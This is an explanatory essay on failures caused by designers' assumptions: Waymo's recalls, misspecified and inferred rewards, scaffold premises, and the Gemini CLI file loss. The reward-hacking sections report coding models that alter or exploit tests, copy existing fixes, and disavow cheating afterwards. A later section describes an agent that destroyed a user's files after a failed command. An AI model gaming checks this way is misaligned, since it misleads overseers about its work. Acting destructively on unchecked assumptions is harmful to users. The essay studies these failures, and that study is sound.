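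Waymo was already working on the problem when NHTSA began investigating in May 2024. Its new software reached the whole fleet on 26 December, and the company reported that the update significantly reduced the likelihood of such collisions. The last of the 16 collisions happened on 11 December, during the rollout, and the filing does not include the software version that car was running.

### School buses

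American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, because children may be crossing. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. These requirements conflict if the software classifies a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus.

In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intended to do. Based on these predictions, the software sometimes concluded that a Waymo car stopped for a school bus was impeding the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) dates the first known case to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then continued past the stop arm.

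Of all the recalls, this one has the clearest evidence of a deliberate design choice, because Waymo describes the courtesy towards buses as a feature it designed. Waymo does not say whether engineers wrote the feature as an explicit rule, or whether the new prediction method was a learned model. The feature had caused no known trouble of this kind until engineers changed a different part of the software. A test of the feature alone, with the old predictions, would have passed.

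Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault. According to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025), Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes of school buses. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed an update that made its cars prioritize staying stopped for a school bus over moving out of its way. The company said it believed its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the Austin school district recorded five more incidents that November, after Waymo had told the district about software changes. Some cars did not get the update until 17 November, so the count alone does not show how many of the five incidents involved updated cars.

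Later evidence is less ambiguous. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry covering nearly 3,000 cars to determine whether the update had worked. Most of the violations it is examining happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The inquiry has not yet established whether the original fault remains or the cars now pass buses for another reason.

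### Floods and dark traffic signals

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going, but the water was too deep. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo describes the defect as a tendency on faster roads to slow but not stop for a lane that might be impassable. Unlike Uber's car in Tempe, this one had recognised the hazard, but its response was safe only if the water was shallow enough to drive through slowly. The filing does not show whether that response was coded or learned.

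The San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025 exposed an assumption that Waymo's remote staff could keep up with requests from its cars, though it led to none of the eight recalls. Traffic signals went dark across much of the city, Waymo cars stalled at junctions, and the company suspended its service. Three days later, Waymo said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power cut, but requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo did not say how many cars got stuck.

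Waymo said it had adopted the protocol of requesting confirmation at dark traffic signals (those without power) out of caution, early in its deployment. The protocol worked as long as dark signals were rare and scattered. For example, if cars request a check at one dark signal in 20 and each check takes a minute, a fleet that meets ten dark signals an hour sends staff one request every two hours. At 10,000 dark signals an hour, staff get 500 requests an hour, enough to keep more than eight people busy without a break. Waymo responded by giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross more decisively, and by revising the protocol for a larger fleet.

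### Closed freeway lanes

A freeway lane that a map shows as open can close for construction within hours. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operations identified and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and decided in June to issue a recall.

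Its explanation, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), is that the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone. Better detection would address only the second fault, because a car could recognise the zone and still swerve into it to avoid something else. Fixing the first requires different priorities. The filing does not show how much each fault contributed, or whether either came from a coded rule or a learned behaviour.

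Waymo's new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority, and slow the car if it might already be in one. Waymo also improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles in work zones, its advance information about planned closures, and the help that remote staff could give. The software remedy was still incomplete when NHTSA received the first version of the filing on 17 June. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, and all its driverless cars had the update by 29 June.

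Waymo's cars then began entering closed freeway lanes again, and the company recorded eight more cases between 1 October and 6 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the company updated its software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", but that within days three more cars drove into lanes marked closed with cones. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) dates those three cases to 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in any of the 11 cases.

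California's Department of Motor Vehicles also cited three cars that entered a closed section of Highway 101 near Burlingame on 5 November (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). It is unclear whether these are the same three cars under a different date. The department barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, calling its operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026).

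Waymo has not published an explanation of why the June remedy did not prevent this. The June recall covered construction zones and only the fifth generation of Waymo's driving system, while the November recall covers closed lanes in general and includes the sixth generation. The remedy may have failed in the situations it was built for, the later closures may have looked different, or some of the cars may have been outside the first recall. Wilkins quotes the November defect as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. This description again combines detection with response, and it does not show whether either was coded or learned.

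The counts also show little improvement. Waymo's June filing lists 13 entries over 38 days, and the November recall lists 11 over 40. The comparison is rough because the June filing mentions uncounted "other events" and neither recall gives the number of freeway miles driven. If Waymo's cars drove many more freeway miles in the autumn, the rate could have fallen substantially.

### People directing traffic

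Police can close a freeway without cones by driving slowly across its lanes to hold back traffic, which is called a traffic break. During one on Highway 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to overtake the officers and went briefly onto the shoulder before they blocked it, according to Rivers. The assumption that a driver may pass slow vehicles when there is room is usually correct, but these vehicles were moving slowly to keep traffic behind them. It is unclear from public accounts which part of the software failed.

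Waymo's other November recall concerns police officers directing traffic by hand. A Waymo car followed an officer's directions at a junction, then was involved in a collision after something blocked the view of the officer. Rivers summarises the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. The software may have dropped the officer's instruction once the officer was out of sight, much as Uber's software dropped a pedestrian's earlier positions when her label changed. But Waymo has described only the sequence of events, not the mechanism, so we can't tell whether the behaviour was coded or learned. The company completed a software update on 6 November, nearly two weeks before it filed the recall.

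### Correcting the software or narrowing where it drives

Waymo corrected its software and narrowed its operational design domain, the stated conditions in which a system is meant to work. In Zave and Jackson's relation, a software correction changes S, the machine's behaviour, so that it meets the requirement in more situations. Narrowing the domain leaves S unchanged and keeps the car out of places where D, the set of assumptions about the road, is likely to be false.

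Restricting where the cars drive is faster than fixing the software because nobody has to find the fault first. Waymo restricted driving near possible floods on the day of the April incident, whereas its cars had been hitting gates and chains for two years by the time it finished updating the software. Restrictions also reduce service. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that freeway driving was available in five of Waymo's 13 operating areas. The company suspended it in all five, although California's order applied only to California. The effect on safety is unclear, since a trip moved from a freeway to city streets passes more junctions and pedestrians.

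Restricting where and when a car drives works better when the company can easily identify the conditions it wants to avoid. A car needs a map that labels freeways correctly in order to stay off them. Waymo uses weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from floods, but these rely on predicting where water will collect, and could miss a flood caused by a burst water main on a dry day. Other conditions can arise on any street without warning. Waymo cannot exclude junctions where an officer is directing traffic, because officers often step in after an unexpected crash or power cut, so the software has to handle those junctions correctly.

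The restrictions also protect people only while they are in force. After the Phoenix entries in April, Waymo limited freeway driving, made operational changes and lifted the limits, but it had seven entries in the Bay Area in May. It limited freeway driving again, updated the software and resumed in June, but had 11 more entries in the autumn. NHTSA therefore treats such restrictions as an interim remedy, and for the flood recall it required Waymo to submit an amended report describing a final remedy. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reports that California's ban will remain until Waymo corrects the issues.

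The school-bus case might have gone better if Waymo had both updated its software and restricted where and when its cars drove. In 2025, Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating around schools while children were arriving and leaving. That restriction would have been easy to define because the places and hours were known, and it would have covered many of the risky encounters whatever their cause. Waymo's filing included only a software remedy, and a year later NHTSA was investigating whether it had worked.

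### Waymo's crash record against human drivers

Rivers quotes Waymo's claim that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers over the same distance. If the figure is right, the lower crash rate matters far more to most road users than the recalls do.

Waymo researchers Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared crash rates for human drivers with those for Waymo's cars over 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They took Waymo's crashes from its mandatory reports to NHTSA. To calculate the human rate, they divided crashes in police records by estimates of the distance driven in the same areas, giving more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. They also adjusted for injuries that nobody reports to the police. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or a death than human drivers would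 have had over the same distance. The adjustments for place and reporting are open to dispute, but serious crashes seldom go unrecorded, and only a very large error in the human rate could reverse the result.

The insurer Swiss Re provided a partly independent check in 2024, in a study co-written with Waymo employees that used liability claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had nine claims for property damage and two for injury, against about 78 and 26 expected for human drivers over the same distance. Claims are a useful second measure because they cover crashes for which Waymo might have to pay, and so mostly exclude those in which another driver hit a Waymo car. Neither study could settle whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculated for RAND in 2016 that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality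 rate was no worse than that of human drivers.

Few of the incidents behind the recalls would affect these comparisons. The 16 collisions with gates and chains injured nobody, and Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault or the closed-lane incidents that autumn. Kusano and colleagues also excluded freeways from their comparison. Waymo's cars can therefore have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers and still repeatedly break rules that protect schoolchildren and road workers.

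The lack of collisions so far is only limited evidence that entering closed lanes is safe. Even if one entry in five ended in a collision, there would be about a 9% chance of seeing none in 11 entries (0.8^11 ≈ 0.086). That calculation assumes the entries are independent, but entries into the same closure by cars with the same software are not, so the evidence is weaker still.

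## Rewards that hold only in the designer's picture of the world

A planner that adds up weighted costs depends on somebody choosing the weights, and people choose them with particular conditions in mind. The same is true in reinforcement learning, where a system tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn a high reward. A reward is a cost with the sign reversed, and designers often write it as a weighted sum:

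r(s) = w·φ(s) = w_1 φ_1(s) + w_2 φ_2(s) + …

Here s is the state of the world, each φ_i measures one feature of it, such as the type of ground under a robot, and the weight w_i sets how many points that feature adds or subtracts. Designers adjust the weights until this proxy reward produces good behaviour in the situations they have thought of, but the weights may be badly wrong in any other situation.

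### A robot that meets lava

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a robot that has to cross open ground to reach a target. Its designer expects only dirt and grass, and the training maps contain nothing else, but the robot later encounters lava.

Suppose each dirt cell subtracts 0.1 points, which encourages short routes, and lava has a weight of 0 because the designer never considered it. The robot can reach the target by crossing eight cells of dirt or four cells of lava. The dirt route scores −0.8 and the lava route scores 0, so the robot crosses the lava. If each lava cell should subtract 10 points, the lava route's true score is −40.

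The robot planned correctly for the reward it had. Leaving lava out of the reward gave it a weight of 0, which had the same effect as rating it harmless and slightly better than dirt. Testing on the original maps could not have exposed the error, because a weight of −10 would have produced the same behaviour there.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot treat the written reward as evidence about the true one. They assume that a designer is likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour that is good, by the true reward, in the training environment:

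P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃)

Here w̃ is the set of weights the designer wrote, and w is a candidate set of true weights. φ̃ is the average amount of each feature on the robot's training routes when it follows w̃, and β sets how good the designer is assumed to be at writing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each candidate w. No training route crosses lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is 0 and the lava weight drops out of the product. The robot learns something about the true weights of dirt and grass but remains as uncertain about lava as it was at the start.

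Uncertainty alone does not keep the robot off the lava. If the candidate weights for lava are −10, 0 and +10, their average is 0, and a robot that maximises the expected reward still drives across it. The researchers therefore have the robot choose the route with the best worst case. Crossing four cells of lava could score −40, so the robot takes the dirt route, which scores −0.8.

In the experiments, this robot avoided lava far more reliably than one that took the written reward literally, even when it had no feature for lava and only 50 raw measurements of each cell. The method worked less well when the reward was based on a closed-set classifier whose only classes were dirt, grass and target. The classifier had to assign every cell to one of these classes, so there was a fair chance that it would label at least one lava cell as the target.

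The method relies on assumptions of its own. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, assumes that the options the designer chose from, and the robot's behaviour under each, are known. The true reward must also be close to some weighted sum of the available features. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that probably no such sum would fit if terrain were recorded only as colour values. Their model of designers' errors is simple and leaves out systematic bias. A robot that avoids whatever it has not seen before will also avoid unfamiliar things that are valuable, such as an unexpected pot of gold.

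The designer no longer has to foresee every kind of terrain, but must record the training environment accurately and model their own mistakes. This is usually an improvement, because developers know much more about where they tested a robot than about everywhere it might go.

### Published rewards for self-driving cars

Rewards in published research also go wrong on ordinary roads. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined 19 publications that used reinforcement learning for driving, most of them from leading conferences and journals. They studied 10 in more detail, usually with help from the papers' authors, and devised eight checks for reward functions. Failing any of the first four shows that the reward is faulty, while failing any of the others is only a warning.

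| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the reward pay for a style of driving instead of an outcome? | 13 of 19 did; 2 more arguably did |
| Does a clearly better trip score higher? | 7 of 9 scored a crash above staying parked |
| How much crash risk does the reward accept? | None of 9 required safer driving than a drunk teenager's |
| Does the trained system exploit a loophole? | One mild case, none catastrophic |
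| Is an important outcome missing? | No count |
| Does the reward count an outcome twice? | No count |
| Did designers tune the reward by trial and error? | 8 of 8 who described their process |
| Is the published description incomplete? | 9 of 10 |

Designers reward a style of driving to speed up learning, a practice called reward shaping. One of the rewards penalised changing lanes. This assumes that staying in lane is better, which is false when a pedestrian ahead is behaving unpredictably and the next lane is empty. In a safe form of shaping, the designer gives each state s a score Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount, the factor by which a reward loses value for each step of delay. Points added on entering a state are then subtracted on leaving it, so the best behaviour stays the same. Of the 10 publications that Knox and colleagues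 studied closely, eight used shaping, and none of them discussed a guarantee of this kind.

For the second check, the researchers compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. The car that crashes can earn the higher reward if the points for half a trip's progress exceed the penalty for crashing.

The third check finds the crash risk at which a reward is indifferent between driving and staying parked. If G is the total reward for a trip and p is the chance of arriving safely, this happens when

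G(parked) = p G(arrive) + (1 − p) G(crash)

Suppose the three totals are 0, 100 and −100. Then p is 0.5, so the reward accepts one crash for every successful trip. If each trip is 10 km and crashes happen halfway, that is one crash every 15 km. Even the most cautious of the nine rewards accepted 2,000 times as many crashes as the researchers' rough estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 or 17. (One of the nine was for a racing game, so real-world standards don't apply to it.)

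One defence of lenient rewards is that a heavy crash penalty may teach an untrained system never to move. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but suggest starting with a competent driving policy or raising the penalty gradually during training. The acceptable risk of a crash should not depend on how well the software currently drives.

Trial-and-error tuning ties a reward most closely to its designer's surroundings. The designer trains a system, watches it drive, adjusts the weights and repeats until the driving looks right. The result may suit only the test roads, learning algorithm and training time used for the tuning. Tuning probably also removed the obvious loopholes, which would explain why the researchers found none that were catastrophic. Their survey covers research papers up to about 2021, so it can't be used to judge the reward or cost functions in today's commercial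 cars.

### Rewards inferred from people's choices

Designers can avoid writing a reward by having an algorithm infer one from what people do, an approach called inverse reinforcement learning. The algorithm still needs a model of how people's choices reflect what they want. The simplest model is that people always choose the best action. A common alternative, Boltzmann rationality, allows for mistakes:

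P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the total future reward a person can expect after taking action a in state s, and a higher β means the person chooses the better action more reliably.

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which errors each model tolerates. The model of perfect choice tolerates none. The Boltzmann model still identifies the best behaviour when people depart from its formula, as long as they choose the best action more often than any other. It still ranks all possible behaviours correctly only if nothing but the value of β is wrong. Neither model guarantees the right answer if the algorithm has the wrong discount or the wrong assumptions about the effects of actions. At the time, Skalse and Abate presumed that a small error in either would lead to a similar reward.

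*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where both rank all behaviours the same way, to 1, where their rankings are opposite. Unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. The paper finds that in any environment where actions affect what happens, any error in the assumed discount factor removes the guarantee that the inferred reward is within 0.5 of the true one.

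Suppose an algorithm infers a person's reward from their behaviour and assumes a discount of 0.91, so 100 points one step away are worth 91 now. If a reward fits the behaviour, it fits equally well after subtracting 91 points for stopping at a café on the way home and adding 100 for leaving one step later, because the two changes cancel. But if the person's discount is really 0.90, the changes add up to −1. If both changes are multiplied by 1,000, they still cancel at 0.91 but add up to −1,000 at 0.90. The algorithm could then infer that someone who likes the café would do almost anything to avoid it.

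A wrong assumption about what actions lead to has a similar effect. For example, a robot on a slippery floor might try to move right and, with equal probability, go right, up and to the right, or down and to the right. A reward of −1 for going straight right and +2 for either diagonal averages +1, so on this floor it is indistinguishable from a reward of +1 for all three. On a dry floor the robot always goes straight, so the first reward discourages moving right and the second encourages it.

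These worst-case results show that a badly wrong reward can fit the evidence, but an algorithm that favours simple rewards would be unlikely to choose one in which tens of thousands of points happen to cancel. Skalse and Abate suggest that limiting the set of possible rewards might avoid some of the problem, provided the set still includes the true reward. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) derives a milder result for a system that cannot observe the whole state. If the system's estimates of the hidden part are accurate enough, a wrong model of the environment adds a calculable amount to the error in the learned reward.

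The usual models also ignore that people may still be learning. According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), an observer who assumes only that a person's choices improve towards the best ones can work out which action the person prefers in each state, but not how they rank the rest. Recovering more requires a stronger assumption, such as Boltzmann rationality, which the paper describes as unrealistic for people.

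### Mistaking means for ends

Many systems learn a reward by asking people to compare pairs of short clips of behaviour. The standard method assumes that people choose the clip with more reward. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) argue that people also consider what a clip will lead to. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may like vegetables, or she may dislike them but eat them for her health. An assistant should cook vegetables more often in the first case and look for a healthier ice cream in the second.

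The mistake can lead an agent to the worst possible result. Suppose a goal is worth 100 points, but an agent can reach it only once every 100 steps and must first pass through a stage where it loses 1 point a step. An agent that keeps reaching the goal averages (100 − 1)/100 = 0.99 points a step. People approve of the intermediate stage because of where it leads, so the learned reward gives it 5 points a step. Under that reward, repeatedly reaching the goal averages only 1.05 points a step, while staying in the intermediate stage earns 5. The agent therefore stays there, never reaches the goal again, and actually loses 1 point a step.

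Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight confusion of means and ends can cause this in a simple three-state environment. They expect the same wherever a valuable goal is hard to revisit and a step towards it is easy to repeat, but have not proved it for more complex environments.

### Why behaviour cannot reveal both wants and irrationality

Behaviour alone is not enough for an algorithm to learn both what people want and how they make mistakes, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward R (what the person wants) and a planner p (which turns wants into behaviour). Then p(R) = π, where π is everything the person would do. Even an observer who knows π completely cannot recover R, because for every possible R, some p produces π.

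Alice's vegetables can illustrate three extreme explanations:

- She wants exactly what she chooses and is perfectly rational.
- She wants the opposite of what she chooses and always picks the worst option.
- She wants nothing and acts out of habit.

All three explanations predict the same behaviour, so watching Alice for longer will not show which is right. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when theories fit equally well, would favour the wrong ones here. Each of the three needs little more than a description of what Alice does, while a realistic account, in which she has various wants and particular weaknesses, is more complicated. This argument is less formal than the rest of their proof because it depends on what counts as a reasonable language for describing the explanations.

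A designer therefore has to assume something about what people want or what mistakes they make. The assumption need not be arbitrary, since people often agree about when someone is acting irrationally and so must share assumptions of this kind. But it is still hard-coded, and the designer cannot check it against data about behaviour.

### When passing tests stands for fixing the code

Learned rewards can also contain preferences that nobody intended. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes an example from OpenAI in which a reward model gave higher scores to text that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained with it learned to mention them. Developers then used some of the resulting text to train further models, several of which became fixated on creatures.

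For programming, developers can run tests instead of relying on a learned judge. As *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains, a typical training task starts with a bug report and the code from before the bug was fixed. A language model edits the code, and the training software runs tests that failed before the original fix and passed after it. The model earns its reward if those tests pass.

The goal is a correct fix, so rewarding the model when the tests pass assumes that they pass only if the code is right. That holds only if the tests cover everything the fix should do and the model cannot alter them or fake their result. The training is also meant to teach the model to debug, and this fails if the model can find the original fix and copy it, because the copied code is correct and earns the same reward as a fix the model worked out.

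Tests written for a project's developers are often incomplete. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a bug in Django, a toolkit for building websites, that affected how its escape() function makes text safe to display. A related function, which turns web addresses into links, also needed a change. The developers' test checks only the output of escape(), so a patch without that second change still passes. *SWE-ABS* (2026) divides such weaknesses into code that no test runs and code whose results the tests check only superficially.

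*SWE-Proof* (2026) took patches that had passed every test in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of bug-fixing tasks, and looked for further tests that each patch would fail and the original fix would pass. It found such tests for 26.8% of the patches. This may overstate the share that are wrong, because a patch can differ from the original fix in ways the bug report leaves open.

### Models that exploit the tests

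Models also interfere with the tests or look for the answer. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that models exploited bugs in METR's scoring code to get impossibly high scores. When asked, the same models disavowed cheating and showed that they knew users did not want it, so knowing users' wishes better would not have been enough to stop them.

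*Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models copied existing fixes during training and testing, taking them from the project's version history, a build folder, or a second copy of the source. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, found in 2026 that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful solutions on a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. When Cursor sealed the version history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Retrieved fixes had accounted for about 55 points of the original score, but the score fell by only 14, so the model could apparently have solved most of those tasks without copying. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

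Researchers disagree about whether more capable models cheat less. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) used tasks that no honest solution can pass, and found that more capable models generally cheated more. *EvilGenie* (2025) found less cheating among more capable Anthropic reasoning models, but could not rule out that the cheating had moved to harder tasks. The two results are compatible, because a more capable model has less need to cheat when it can solve the task honestly, and no model can do so in *ImpossibleBench*. Task ambiguity had a much larger effect than capability in *EvilGenie*. Three commercial coding agents wrote the expected test answers into their code on at most 2.1% of clear problems, but on 22% to 44% of ambiguous ones.

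*SpecBench* (2026) gives some support to the idea that the problem moves to harder tasks. It let models see one set of tests while they built a program, then ran a hidden set that combined the program's features in realistic ways. Every model could pass all the visible tests, but the gap between visible and hidden scores grew with the complexity of the task and was larger for weaker models. Part of that gap may reflect ordinary bugs, since a program can fail hidden tests even if the model never tried to game the visible ones.

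### Repairing the tests and the surroundings

The simplest remedy is to remove opportunities to exploit the reward, though this works only for those that somebody has found. The *Maco-RL* team deleted version histories and spare copies that contained the answer, and restored the protected test files so that a model's changes to them could not affect its score.

Better tests address incompleteness directly. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) trained a model twice on the same 4,889 tasks, once with their original tests and once with stronger ones. The model scored 59.1 after 200 training steps with the stronger tests, but never exceeded 55.5 in 350 steps with the originals. Only the tests differed, so this is good evidence that the false premise in the reward had limited what the model learned.

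Checking a repaired test requires running it. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) asked an AI judge whether new tests would block known exploits. The researchers then ran the tests and found that 30 of the 61 positive verdicts they could check were wrong. The judge reported that seven exploitable tasks had been repaired, but only one had.

Telling a model not to cheat is easier but unreliable. In one comparison in MIRI's overview, a model exploited the reward in 80% of attempts with the original prompt, and in 95% when the prompt asked it to use only methods the task's designer probably intended. The instruction clearly did not solve the problem, though a single comparison doesn't establish that it made things worse.

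*SWE-Proof* instead asked models to write a formal specification of the fix and a computer-checked proof that their code met it. The additional tests then lowered the average score by only 0.1 percentage points, compared with 27.0 when models wrote the specification in structured English. A proof removes the reliance on a finite set of tests, but it cannot establish whether the specification describes what users need, which still requires validation.

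### Goals that outlive their concepts

The rewards discussed so far refer to things the system continues to represent, such as terrain or test results. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers an agent whose goal uses concepts that its model of the world later drops. For example, programmers might define the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature in terms of the movement of atoms. If the agent then replaces classical physics with a quantum model that does not represent atoms as distinct objects, its goal no longer refers to anything in the model. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

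Programmers could avoid this problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings, which remain meaningful when the model changes. De Blanc objects that the readings are only a proxy for the state of the world, and that the agent might manipulate them, much as coding models alter their tests.

His alternative is to translate the new model into the old one. U gives the value of each state in the old model, and φ assigns each new state to one or more old states with certain probabilities. The value of a new state is the average of U over those old states, weighted by their probabilities. (This φ is unrelated to the features in a reward.) A program searches for the φ, and a translation in the other direction, that make the two models' predictions about the results of actions and the sensor readings match as closely as possible.

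De Blanc tested this on an agent whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent starts with a model in which the corridor has four cells, then discovers that it has five. The program matched the two ends correctly and split the new middle cell about equally between the two old middle cells, so the agent still goes to the right-hand end. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It handles only models with a finite number of states, takes too much computation for large ones, and assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same.

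The example is also easy because the agent can see when it is at the end of the corridor. Suppose the goal had been the second cell from the left. In the four-cell corridor, that cell is both one step from the left-hand end and two steps from the right-hand end. In the five-cell corridor, those descriptions pick out different cells, the second and the third. De Blanc's translation would give the second cell a value of 1 and the third about 0.5, so the agent would go to the second. That is right if the designer wanted it one step from the left-hand end, but wrong if the designer wanted it two steps from the right-hand end.

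## Agent scaffolds that fix where things are and what the model can do

A language-model agent can have the right goal and still fail because of its scaffold, the software around the model, which many developers call a harness. Scaffolds contain assumptions about the machine they run on and about what the model can do.

### One turn of the loop

Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, tested models on a task that shows the loop at its simplest. The agent has to create two blank files in a named folder. The folder does not exist yet, and the instructions do not mention this. Each turn has four steps:

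1. The scaffold assembles the context, which is all the text the model will read: the instructions, descriptions of the tools and a record of earlier turns.
2. The scaffold sends the context to the model, which replies with a tool call, such as a request to write a file at a given path.
3. The scaffold runs the tool, usually in a sandbox, an environment meant to keep the agent away from the rest of the computer.
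4. The scaffold adds the tool's result to the record, and the next turn begins.

The scaffold has to send the whole record every time because, as Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) explains, the interface through which software calls the company's Claude models keeps no memory of earlier turns. Developers rely on different premises at each point in the loop:

| Step | Typical premises |
|---|---|
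| Assembling the context | Files are where the instructions place them; the operating system is the expected one; the machine starts in a known state, often an empty one |
| Calling the model | The reply will be in a format the scaffold can read; the model cannot do certain things without help |
| Running the tool | The system will interpret the command as the model intended |
| Returning the result | The result shows whether the command worked |
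| Repeating the loop | The task will fit within a set number of turns |

In Roig's task, an agent that wrongly assumes the folder exists gets an error when it tries to write the first file, and can then create the folder. IBM's Granite 4 Small created the folder first and succeeded in 29 of 30 trials. In the other trial, it omitted the final brace from its tool call. The scaffold replied that the call was not valid JSON, the required format, and the model failed to correct it in 19 more attempts. Roig had limited each trial to 20 turns to stop models that kept repeating a failure. On a larger version of the task, with many folders and files, the same limit could stop an agent that had recovered from early errors and needed more turns.

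Bug reports give some idea of how often such premises cause problems. In *Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short*, Zhu, Mu and colleagues (2026) classified 5,669 reports about five frameworks, which developers use to build scaffolds. They also sampled 250 reports from each of four frameworks to compare with older deep-learning software. The most common cause in the sample, at 18.9%, was a mismatch between a framework's expected configuration and the actual environment. Another 9.4% came from model replies in an unexpected format, and 2.0% from overlooked features of the hardware or operating system.

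Of the sampled bugs, 5.5% showed up as crashes, compared with 51.4% in the deep-learning software. In 76% of cases the framework did something its users didn't expect, often without stopping. Bug reports cover only the failures that somebody noticed, so the true share of silent failures may be higher.

### The Gemini CLI file loss

In July 2025, Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line, lost a user's files after acting on a false assumption about a folder. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* dates the loss to 21 July. The user, Anuraag Gupta, was a product lead at the cybersecurity company Cyware who was trying out the agent. Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files* quotes him describing himself as a "curious product manager" and not a developer.

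Gupta asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and move the files there into another folder, "anuraag_xyz project". In Gupta's account, the agent then went through these steps:

1. It reported that it could not rename the folder it was running in, and proposed creating the new folder and moving the files.
2. It ran `mkdir`, the command that creates a folder, to make "anuraag_xyz project" one level up. The command failed, and no folder appeared.
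3. It carried on as if the folder existed and ran `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`. The asterisk stands for every file, and the two dots for the folder one level up.
4. Windows renamed each file to "anuraag_xyz project", and each one overwrote the file before it.
5. When Gupta asked it to undo the changes, it tried to recover the files from a folder that had never existed.

The fourth step depends on a quirk of the `move` command. It puts a file into the target if the target is an existing folder and otherwise renames the file, according to tldr's *move*, a short command reference. Suppose a folder contains a.txt, b.txt and c.txt, and the target folder doesn't exist. `move` renames a.txt to "anuraag_xyz project", replaces it with b.txt, and then replaces that with c.txt, so only the contents of c.txt survive. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure*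 (2025) repeats this explanation.

Gupta's post may be wrong about how the files disappeared. Gupta admitted knowing almost nothing about Windows commands and writing that part of the analysis with AI help. In a Hacker News discussion of the post, copied by frontpage, one commenter wrote that the Windows Command Prompt refuses to move several files onto one filename. Another pointed out that the agent's output never showed a leftover file with the new name, and suspected that the sandbox had interfered with paths outside the project.

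The incident database describes Gupta's record as a PowerShell conversation, and PowerShell, a different Windows shell, has its own version of `move`. According to Microsoft, that version renames the first file and then reports that a file of that name already exists, which should leave the other files where they were. A single command would therefore not cause the chain of overwriting in either shell. Moving the files one at a time could cause it in the Command Prompt, where, according to Microsoft, `move` prompts before overwriting a file unless a batch script runs it. The more reliable part of Gupta's account is that the agent moved the files before confirming that the folder existed.

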